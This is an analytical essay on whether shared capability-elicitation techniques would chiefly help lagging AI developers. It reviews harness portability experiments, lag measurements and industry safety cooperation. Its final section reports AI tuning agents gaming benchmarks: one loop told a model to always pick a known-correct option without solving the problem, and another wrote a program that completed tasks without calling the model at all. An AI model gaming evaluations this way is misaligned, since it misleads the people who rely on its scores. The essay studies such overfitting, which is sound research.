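# Whether jointly developed elicitation techniques chiefly benefit lagging AI developers

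## What capability elicitation is and what companies could pool

Capability elicitation means finding out how well an existing AI model can perform by improving its prompts, its tools, the software around it or its fine-tuning (a short round of further training). AI developers do this partly because customers pay for performance and partly for safety. To learn whether its model could help someone break into a hospital's network, a company needs to see the model at its best. In 2026 the largest developers began to talk about testing for safety together. If those talks ever lead to a *pool*, a set of techniques that rival developers build together or share, the companies with the weakest models might gain the most from it.

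### A score belongs to a model and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a bug in a large program, it needs other software to show it the files, run the commands it writes, return the error messages and record what it has tried. The prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model acts make up its *harness*, which many papers call a "scaffold".

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, and divides the harness into six parts. An observation interface determines what the model sees of its surroundings. A context manager selects what goes into the model's next input. A control loop sets the order of thinking, acting and checking. An action interface defines what the model may do, such as editing a file or running a test.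 A store keeps notes and intermediate files from one step to the next, and a verification layer checks results and helps the system recover from errors. A fault in any of these parts can make the agent fail a task that the model was able to do, so the survey treats performance as a property of the model and harness together.

When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, a safety tester knows that it can do the task, but a failure shows only that it failed with that harness on those attempts. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice network, and the harness cuts off the scanning tool's output after fifty lines, while the only vulnerable machine appears on line sixty. The tester would record a failure, even though someone with a better harness could later get the same model to succeed.

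Developers commonly tie their precautions to capability thresholds, so a test that understates a model's ability also delays the precautions. Testers can reasonably allow for this by treating a model as dangerous while its scores are still some way below the threshold. But the right size for that margin depends on how far scores would rise with better elicitation, which is hard to know without doing the better elicitation.

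### Harness work and fine-tuning

Elicitation techniques fall into two families. One, harness work, leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. The standard example is SWE-agent, a software repair system built by Princeton University researchers in 2024. They noticed that language models work poorly with tools made for people, so they designed tools for the model: a file viewer that shows about a hundred lines at a time, a search command that returns short lists, and an editor that rejects changes containing syntax errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18% of a set of 300 tasks drawn from real bug reports, while the same model with an ordinary command line solved 11%. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with being the first to show empirically that interface design matters when the model stays fixed.

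Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In August 2025, OpenAI was about to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned the model themselves in the ways they feared an attacker might. They rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats, and gave it a web browser. They also trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's closed models, and the company went ahead with the release.

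If the result had gone the other way, OpenAI's own safety test would have produced a dangerous model. Elicitation techniques are odd things to share because they can improve the ability they measure, whereas a crash-test rig doesn't make cars faster. A harness that raises a model's score in a hacking test makes the model better at hacking, in the lab or anywhere else, and a fine-tuning recipe that brings out a skill leaves behind a model that has it. People can disagree about whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches a new one, though it clearly uncovers one when researchers train a model to hide a skill and then recover it. For a tester worried about misuse, the distinction matters little because the attacker ends up with the skill either way.

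A pool of elicitation techniques would contain working harness code, prompts, tool designs, training data and reward schemes for fine-tuning, and perhaps also knowledge of what does not work, which saves newcomers a good deal of time. These differ in kind from what companies can share more easily, such as test questions, scores, incident reports or access to each other's models. Some of the techniques would have narrow uses. A tool for reading the output of network scanners is of little use to a company that wants a better legal assistant, but a good method for managing a long context would help with nearly everything the company sells.

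### Counting successes

Elicitation experiments often use two measures of success, which can differ widely for the same model. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Take four tasks with five attempts at each. The model succeeds five times on task A, twice on task B, once on task C and never on task D. That makes eight successes in twenty attempts, so pass@1 is 40%. It solved three of the four tasks at least once, so pass@5 is 75%. For values of k in between, testers usually calculate the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from those on record, include at least one success. With n attempts on a task and c successes, that chance is

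1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 2 the formula gives 1 for task A, 0.7 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for D, and the average, pass@2, is 52.5%.

Elicitation can raise pass@1 from 40% towards 75% without enabling the model to solve any new tasks. A harness that makes the model check its work and start again after an error might lift pass@1 most of the way to 75%, even if the model still can't solve task D. Solving task D would extend what the model can do, but a reader who sees only pass@1 can't tell which kind of improvement occurred.

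Which measure matters for safety depends on the attacker's situation. Pass@k matters when an attacker can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, twenty attempts produce at least one success about 88% of the time. For an attacker who gets only one attempt before being detected, the relevant measure is pass@1.

### Who leads and who lags in late 2026

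Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leaders, which here means developers whose best models are at or near the frontier of capability. Their best models score close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research organization Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November issue).

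*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated December 3, 2026, is the newest independent measurement of how far models whose weights anyone can download trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model he examined, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

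This kind of lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases something new. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Earlier flagship releases had roughly similar lags. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind on release and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

The gap looks wider for hacking skills. Mantell and Stewart report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the version of Epoch's index that covers cybersecurity, scored about as well as the closed leaders had six to seven months before, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a gap of four to seven months in its summer tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that quotes the institute's figures, adds that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks where a model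 must carry out an extended attack. Anthropic's researchers, who have an interest in how a Chinese competitor appears, found a similar gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help, an ability Anthropic had announced in its own Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier.

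The longest estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier across a broad set of benchmarks.

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon are *near followers*, meaning developers some months behind the leaders, with capable models and research staff. A *distant laggard* is a developer whose models are far weaker than the leaders'. These measurements provide little information about distant laggards because they all track the best open-weight models. "Lagging developer" covers both groups, but there is no reason to assume that a technique that helps Moonshot would also help a small company with a model two years out of date.

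The measured gap may be shorter or longer than the true one. Leaders may have reached a given score earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, which would make the true gap longer. An index can also overstate what followers' models can do. When Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own office work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and open-weight models struggled even with those. But every score also depends on the harness the model runs in, and a follower's model may have had a less suitable one. If so, part of the measured gap comes from weaker elicitation, and pooling techniques could close that part without training a better model.

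### What the companies have done together

OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the best-known joint exercise in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its own internal safety evaluations on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Most of the tests examined how the models tend to behave, such as whether they flatter users, resist jailbreaks or scheme against instructions, rather than the upper limit of what they could do. The companies exchanged access and results, and neither company's account describes sharing a method for making a model perform better.

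Shared open-source tools come closer. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a framework in which anyone can write and run evaluations. It includes ready-made harness components, such as agent loops and tools for running code, that any developer can download, whether leading or lagging. But these components are generic, and there is no particular reason to expect a public toolkit to include what a leading company has learned about getting the last ten points out of a model on a hard task.

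On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, quotes him on the value of working together but names no shared technique. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies had begun discussing such a body even before the essay. Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026) recounts the immediate dispute over whether such cooperation needs an exemption from antitrust law.

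The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, with a launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027. It is expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. All of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. 李's fuller summary of the same reporting on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds two details that are relevant to elicitation.

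The working group had not decided whether the body should take a direct part in safety and capability tests. If it does, it will need good harnesses, and the three companies are the obvious sources. Even a written testing standard might have to specify how hard a tester must try, with which tools and over how many attempts. If it did so in enough detail, the standard would itself be a published elicitation technique.

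The planners also do not expect Meta or the many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover their models later if those models become capable enough. A pool of only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would include no lagging developers. Lagging developers would benefit only if the pool admitted more members or the techniques got out through publication, departing staff or theft.

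The public accounts of the 2025 exercise and the 2026 cooperation do not show that rival developers already pool their elicitation methods. This is weak evidence that they don't, because the accounts of the 2026 talks are short and partly anonymous, and a company sharing its best methods with a competitor would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. For now, pooling is a possibility that people debate, and the debate has to rely on experiments with published techniques.

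### The claim in five premises

The claim that a pool would chiefly benefit lagging developers depends on several other claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

1. The techniques are portable. *Portability* is how much of a technique's gain survives when someone moves it unchanged to another model. If a leader's harness works only with the leader's model, a follower who receives it has to do most of the work again.

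2. Weaker models gain more than stronger ones from the same technique. One can tell a plausible story for this, in which the harness supplies planning and checking that a strong model already does unaided. Guo and colleagues describe developers increasingly training such habits into the models themselves. The opposite story is about as plausible: a weak model may be unable to use good tools.

3. The gains matter on hard tasks. A harness that takes a weak model from 60% to 90% on easy problems may be worth money, but it does not bring the model's owner much closer to the frontier, and it probably does not make the model much more dangerous.

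4. Fine-tuning behaves the same way as harness work. It might not, since a recipe for training depends on data, computing power and the model that one starts from. If this premise fails, the claim could still hold for harnesses alone.

5. Lagging developers could not get the techniques otherwise. Papers, open-source code, new hires and the leaders' own products all carry know-how out of the leading companies. If a follower can collect the same techniques from those sources within a few weeks, the pool has given it a few weeks, however large the gains in the other four premises turn out to be.

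## How to tell who benefits most

In an invented example, a pool produces a new harness, and two companies try it on the same tasks. The leader's model goes from a 90% success rate to 95%, and the follower's from 40% to 50%. The follower has gained ten points and the leader five, which narrows the gap from 50 points to 45. But the leader has halved its failure rate, while the follower has cut its rate by a sixth, from 60% to 50%. Whether the pool "chiefly benefits" the follower depends on which of these measures one cares about. It also depends on how many months of its lead the leader has lost and how much money each company makes from the change.

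### Points and odds

A success rate can't go above 100%, so a model that starts at 90% has little room to gain points. Its remaining gains can still be worth a lot. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, work out how many tasks a system completes, on average, before its first error. With a success rate of p, the answer is

p / (1 − p).

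In the example, that number rises from 9 to 19 tasks for the leader and from two-thirds of a task to one for the follower. Anyone who wants to leave an agent running overnight would notice the leader's improvement much more.

The same fraction gives the odds of success, and its logarithm is called the log-odds. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used log-odds to compare 809 language models because log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model). In their data, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. At that rate, the leader's gain in the example (0.75) is equivalent to using about nine times as much training compute, and the follower's gain (0.41) to using about three times as much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in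 *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this kind of figure a compute-equivalent gain and use it to compare techniques tested on different benchmarks. Both multiples depend on the benchmark behind the 0.79, but the leader's would be larger with any positive slope.

In log-odds terms, a neutral technique might be one that multiplies both companies' odds by the same factor. If the harness had done this, the follower would have reached about 58%, gaining eighteen points to the leader's five. So a weak model may gain more points than a strong one simply because the strong one was already near the top of the scale.

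Over the long run, the answer can depend entirely on which measure is used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers who keep raising their spending on compute with developers on a fixed budget, who benefit only from better chips and algorithms. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, since both approach that limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, for reasonably smooth curves). The paper gives the example of two software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each batch, and in time she will see hardly any difference between the two developers' models. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and for him the frontier model stays ahead.

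### Months and money

When an improvement comes from elicitation, a lag measured in months reflects the follower's gain but not the leader's. In the invented example, if the leader's models first reached 40% twelve months ago and 50% nine months ago, the new harness cuts the follower's lag from twelve months to nine, regardless of the leader's own rise to 95%.

The comparison is also a little unfair because the follower's model runs in a new harness and the leader's old model runs in an old one. Re-running the leader's old models in the new harness might show that one from eleven months ago already reaches 50%. In that case, the pool would have saved the follower one month instead of three.

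Published lags are too rough to show savings of that size. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score itself to be higher. CAISI's eight-month estimate came from its own set of benchmarks. Epoch also found that the lag of Chinese models behind American ones had varied between four and fourteen months since 2023.

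Commercial value doesn't closely follow any of these scales. Tucker and colleagues point out that the same improvement earns more for a company with more customers, which tends to favor leaders. In a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, a technique that improves every product without changing their order is worth nothing to the company in second place. Many products also can't be sold below some level of reliability. In the example, the technique gives the follower a product it can sell if customers will pay for an agent that succeeds half the time, but if they require 95%, it gives the leader one instead and the follower earns nothing from its ten-point gain.

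Open models may have recently crossed a threshold like this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the attention it drew in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but Raschka's lags alone would not reveal such a change.

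### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a way to think about who gains when a technology gets cheaper for everyone. They took the idea from Tucker and colleagues, who had applied it to training data, and applied it to the cost of training compute. In their model, a developer's performance p depends on its investment i in training compute:

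p = f(i).

As chips and algorithms improve, f rises, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance, so the developers with the most money can reach capabilities that nobody had before. By the time a smaller company can train a model with capability X, the largest investor may have moved on to capability Y, so it can keep its lead even as older capabilities spread.

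In these terms, a pool chiefly benefits lagging developers if its access effect outweighs its performance effect. But the model makes three simplifying assumptions, which its authors later relax: each developer's investment stays constant, all developers have equal access to the improvements, and each can use only the models it trains itself. The last two assumptions fit elicitation poorly.

Elicitation is cheap to develop because it starts from an existing model. Davidson and colleagues found that even fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost. A company can therefore cross a threshold with a model it already has, without waiting until it can afford a new one. It doesn't need its own model either, since anyone who rents a leader's model can put a better harness around it. Some of the access effect would then go to the leader's customers, who are not lagging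 developers.

A technique that is cheap to develop can still be expensive to run. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a second model rates a hundred candidate solutions and submits the one it rates highest, which makes each answer about 200 times as expensive. A developer short of chips could demonstrate such a technique in a test and still be unable to offer it to customers.

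The improvement may also be uneven. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat capability as a straight line plotted against the logarithm of training compute. An innovation can raise the whole line, so that everyone gains equally, or make it steeper, so that the gain depends on a model's training compute. They left the importance of this effect to future work. There is some evidence that new training methods make the line steeper. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that developers at the compute frontier have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have.

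Elicitation techniques need not follow either pattern. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Just a Wrapper?* that the same harness helps some models a lot and others little. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques work only once a model is big enough, which would exclude developers far behind the leaders before those close behind.

The biggest difference may be where the pool's techniques come from. An advance in chips or algorithms is new to everyone, as is a harness that the pool's members invent together, but a harness that the leader already uses and then shares is new only to the others. Suppose the leader in the invented example had used the harness all along and so started at 95%. Only the follower would then gain from the pool, whichever scale is used, and the gap would fall from 55 points to 45. A pool that mostly collects existing know-how would have an access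 effect and almost no performance effect. The claim that lagging developers benefit most is therefore much easier to defend for shared techniques than for jointly developed ones.

### From models to developers

Experiments on elicitation compare models, so a finding that weak models gain more does not show that lagging developers gain more, because leading developers sell weak models too. In Epoch's data from May 2026, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model, nano, scored 146 on the capabilities index, and GLM-5, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, scored 147. GPT-5.4 mini scored 149 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148. If a harness greatly improves models at this level, OpenAI can use it to make its cheap products better, and lagging developers face stronger competition at the bottom of the market as well as at the top.

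Some experiments include no lagging developer. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran three harnesses with five models on a set of questions for AI assistants. Three of the models came from Anthropic (the large Opus, the medium Sonnet and the small Haiku), one from Google and one from OpenAI. The differences between Opus and Haiku may be evidence about model size, but they are weaker evidence about Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models were trained differently and may have learned to work with different tools.

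Models from the same company also differ widely. After adjusting for training compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute. Across the 809 models, the developer's identity accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores, and factors specific to each model accounted for about 47%. These figures describe training, cover models released up to March 2025, and exclude reasoning models, but they are still a reason not to judge a company's prospects from one of its models.

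The same study suggests that techniques help less at the frontier, where compute explained 80–90% of performance. Proprietary and shared methods mattered much more for small, efficient models. Near followers are often short of compute. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 used about eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, though the figure for GPT-5, a closed model, is speculative. Pooling techniques would not change that difference. Some followers also lack the staff to use methods developed elsewhere.

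Another problem is the baseline. Experimenters usually measure a technique's gain over a simple harness, but Moonshot runs its models in its own harness, so a pool would give it only the improvement over that. If the follower in the example could already reach 48% with its in-house software, the pool would add only two points, even if a paper reports a gain from 40% to 50%.

### What each reader should measure

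A competition authority wants to know whether buyers will have more acceptable products to choose from, and at what price. A gain in a follower's score therefore matters mainly when it lifts the score to the level at which customers start to buy. The authority could count the developers above that level for each important use, with and without the pool, and look at what they charge.

Safety regulators need to know how many actors can carry out a particular dangerous task, and how much time passes between the first actor and the next ones. Pilz and colleagues call that interval the critical period, because it is when society can prepare defenses. A general capability index is a poor guide to the critical period. Cloutier and colleagues consider Kimi K3 fit for much paid coding work, but it performed significantly below the newest frontier models in the preliminary hacking tests reported in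 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A count of actors can also miss part of the danger. Fogelson and colleagues observe that some harms are mostly complete once a model passes a threshold, while others grow with the number of targets or the speed of an attack. If the harm keeps growing, a regulator may have more reason to worry about the leader's five-point gain than the follower's ten-point gain.

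A company deciding whether to join should compare its expected profit inside the pool with its profit outside, counting what its rivals would gain in each case. A follower should measure its gain against its own best harness and subtract whatever it would have learned anyway. A leader should weigh the months of lead it would give up against the failures it could remove on the tasks its customers pay for. It might reasonably join a pool that gives its rivals more points than it gets itself, provided that the techniques are new to it and buyers still prefer its product.

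## Whether a harness tuned on one model helps another

Researchers usually test portability with the same experiment. They tune a harness on one model (the source model), freeze it, and run it unchanged on other models. Each receiving model also attempts the tasks in a plain harness, and the difference between its two scores is what the frozen harness added. As a fraction,

portability = gain on the receiving model / gain on the source model.

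If a harness adds ten points to the source model's score and six to another model's, its portability is 60%. The second model's owner benefits, but if the source model was already ahead, its lead grows by four points. That lead, measured in points, shrinks only when portability exceeds 100%. The first premise can therefore be true, and lagging developers can benefit, without the gap narrowing.

In most recent experiments, an AI agent tunes the harness. This makes the experiments repeatable, but they are better evidence about automatically tuned harnesses than about those that a leading developer's engineers have refined over months of use.

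### How Agentic Harness Engineering works

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a deliberately bare harness. It had one tool, for running shell commands, and a short system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every task). An agent could then add or change seven kinds of component, each in its own file. These components included tools, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps, for instance to check its work before it finishes.

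GPT-5.4, at its "high" reasoning setting, played all three roles in the loop. Each round went as follows.

1. A working agent attempts every task at least twice with the current harness.
2. A program compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous round's edits, and undoes the edits that failed.
3. A debugging agent reads the logs, which run to millions of tokens, and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
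4. An editing agent changes the harness. For each change it records the evidence, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.

The editing agent can't change the scoring program, the choice of model or the reasoning setting, which rules out the easiest ways of cheating. About a third of its predicted fixes came true, five times the rate of random guessing. It was much worse at predicting damage, and foresaw only 11% of the tasks its edits broke.

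Ten rounds of tuning on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, took about 32 hours. Over those rounds, GPT-5.4's pass@1 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues report 71.9% for Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness.

Each new component was tested alone in the bare harness to find the source of the gain. The memory, a list of twelve lessons about awkward cases, added 5.6 points. The new tools added 3.3 and the middleware 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. The three positive effects sum to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3, partly because several components made the model check the same work again. On the 30 hardest tasks, where the extra checks used up turns the model needed, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%.

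If this holds generally, working code and recorded lessons should matter more to a pool than prompts. Lin and colleagues go further and conclude that such components carry over between models while written strategy does not. The ablation is weak evidence for that conclusion because it used only GPT-5.4.

### The gaps before and after

Lin and colleagues then ran the frozen harness on three models from other companies. All three improved.

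| Model | Bare harness | Tuned harness | Gain (points) | Gap to GPT-5.4 before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (source) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 | 18.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 | 33.2 | 35.4 |

Portability is 138% for DeepSeek's model, 86% for Qwen and 70% for Gemini Flash-Lite. These figures are high for a harness that nobody adapted to the new models, but only DeepSeek's model got closer to GPT-5.4. The other two fell slightly further behind. The pattern is the same in log-odds, where GPT-5.4 gained 0.38, DeepSeek's model 0.41, Qwen 0.26 and Gemini Flash-Lite 0.21.

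The changes in the gap are all small. With 89 tasks, each task is worth 1.1 points, so Qwen's gap widened by less than one task and that of DeepSeek's model narrowed by two or three. The safest reading is that the harness helped every model and left the gaps between them about the same.

GPT-5.4 also had an advantage over other models because the loop had fitted the harness's time and step limits to it at the high reasoning setting. When Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at the medium and extra-high settings, it gained only 2.3 points at each, less than a third of its gain at high. At extra-high, it ran out of time more often, which counts as a failure. A lagging developer that received this harness could reset the limits in an afternoon and might recover some of the gain its model lost in the transfer. Portability, which by definition allows no adjustment, may therefore understate what a competent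 recipient would get.

Another part of GPT-5.4's advantage comes from selection. Lin and colleagues kept whichever harness scored best on the 89 tasks and reported that score, and the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated slightly by luck. The receiving models' scores don't have this bias, though they come from the same 89 tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the harness works on new models only for the tasks used to select it. When GPT-5.4 used the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, it solved two more tasks (75.6% rather than 75.2%) and used 12% fewer tokens.

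### Transfers on tasks the tuning never touched

Three other groups kept some tasks back from the tuning, which makes their transfer results more convincing in that respect.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, tuned a harness on GPT-5.3-Codex. The harness stores past attempts with a diagnosis of each, and before a new task it looks up similar cases and adjusts itself. Sharing such a harness therefore means sharing these records as well as code. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 72.2% to 80.6%, and six other models improved by between 3.8 points (GPT-4.1) and 23.3 points (Z.ai's GLM-5).

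The six models gained about ten points on average, more than the source model's 8.4, but without GLM-5 the average is only 7.4. GLM-5's gap to the source model fell from 22.2 points to 7.3, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 38.9 to 36.2. The gaps for Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 fell three to five points further behind.

These results come from only 18 tasks, so each task is worth 5.6 points. GLM-5's striking result is a difference of about four tasks, and GPT-4.1's gain is less than one. Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and say that larger studies are needed. Still, all six models improved, which is fairly good evidence that the harness helps models in general but poor evidence about which models it helps most.

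*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 300 tasks in GAIA2, a simulated smartphone on which an assistant handles a person's messages, calendar and so on. The test tasks involved different simulated people from the tuning tasks. The harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, the source model, from 53.0% to 62.0%. The same harness, unchanged, raised the score of the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%. That is a portability of 62%, and Opus's lead over Haiku grew from 23.0 points to 26.4.

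Haiku was also tested with harnesses that two rival methods had tuned on Opus. It scored 31.4% with the harness from GEPA, which rewrites only prompts, and 30.2% with the one from Meta-Harness. These harnesses had barely helped Opus either, adding 1.6 and 0.2 points, so there was almost no gain to carry over. The Haiku results therefore don't show that the harnesses fit only the model they were tuned on.

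A stripped-down version of AutoSaddler gives a better example of a gain that did not transfer between models. This version used a single model call to guess the cause of each failure instead of investigating the logs and code. The resulting harness still raised Opus's score by 4.8 points, but Haiku scored 0.8 points lower with it than with the default harness. Scores varied by three or four points between runs, so this is only a hint that fixes based on guesses may help one model but not another.

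Park and colleagues found that changes to executable code and changes to instructions repaired similar shares of failing tasks (55% and 58%), but the new instructions broke 17% of the tasks that had been working, compared with 8% for the new code. This fits the ablation by Lin and colleagues, in which the prompt was the only component that did harm.

In *Harness Compass* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tuned a harness on GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning turned off, and then moved it to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for tuning and forbade any edit that named a particular task, test or piece of code under repair. On the 450 tasks held out for testing, GPT-5.4's score rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 70.2% to 73.6%.

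Portability here was about 39%, and the gain was uneven. Sonnet improved by eight points on the 50 tuning tasks, more than twice its gain on the rest, even though the tuning had not used Sonnet. Either part of the harness was specific to those tasks, or Sonnet was lucky on two or three of them. The largest gain that Zhang and colleagues mention for Sonnet on a single software project was on astropy, an astronomy library, where it went from 45.5% to 63.6%, solving four more of the benchmark's 22 astropy tasks.

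In this case the gap narrowed from 18.6 points to 13.2 because the harness was tuned on the weaker model. With AutoSaddler, the harness was tuned on the stronger model and the gap widened. In both cases the model used for tuning gained more, which suggests that a pool's effect on the gap may depend a good deal on whose model its members tune on. If a leader built a harness around its own model and then shared it, followers would gain less from it than the leader did. Members could reduce that difference by tuning on several companies' models at once.

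Some of the evidence suggests that followers have more to gain from good harnesses. These four experiments include eleven transfers to a different model, five of them to models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). In three of those five, the receiving model gained more than the source model; in one it gained the same, and in one it gained less. The receiving model never gained more than the source model in the six transfers to models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But three of the five follower results come from the test with only 18 tasks, and the followers' models also started from low scores, which may matter more than who made them.

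### Gains that belong to the benchmark

A harness can score well on a new model for reasons that have little to do with good engineering. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gains from automatic tuning into three parts. For each tuned harness they built two comparison versions: the plain harness with as much computation as the tuned one uses (ten attempts and a majority vote, say), and the tuned harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. Then

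extra computation = plain harness with more computation − plain harness

overfitting = tuned harness − tuned harness without shortcuts

remainder = tuned harness without shortcuts − plain harness with more computation.

In 21 settings where tuning produced a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on genuine improvement, because some shortcuts may have escaped notice. A follower could get the gain from extra computation without any pool, by running its model more times.

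Their most extreme case comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. To help a tiny Qwen model, the tuning agent (Claude Opus 4.8) wrote a 503-line program that listed where each kind of object is usually found and how to do each chore. The program completed every chore in the tuning set without ever calling the Qwen model.

Such a harness would pass a portability test on that benchmark, since it scores 100% with any model. It would also seem to close the gap between strong and weak models. Ding and colleagues tuned a separate harness for each of five Qwen models, and all five reached 100% on the tuning tasks, although the smallest had started at 0% and the largest at 62%. They attribute 98% of those gains to overfitting. Researchers can't distinguish overfitting from useful help if their transfer experiment reuses the tuning tasks.

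They also ran the Agentic Harness Engineering loop with Opus 4.8. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the loop gained 48.6 points, all from overfitting. Of the 35 tuning questions, 21 include an option stating that another answer is right but a stronger result can be proved. That option is always correct. The loop found this pattern and instructed the model to pick that option without solving the problem. Testing on held-out questions doesn't expose this shortcut, because the same option appears in them.

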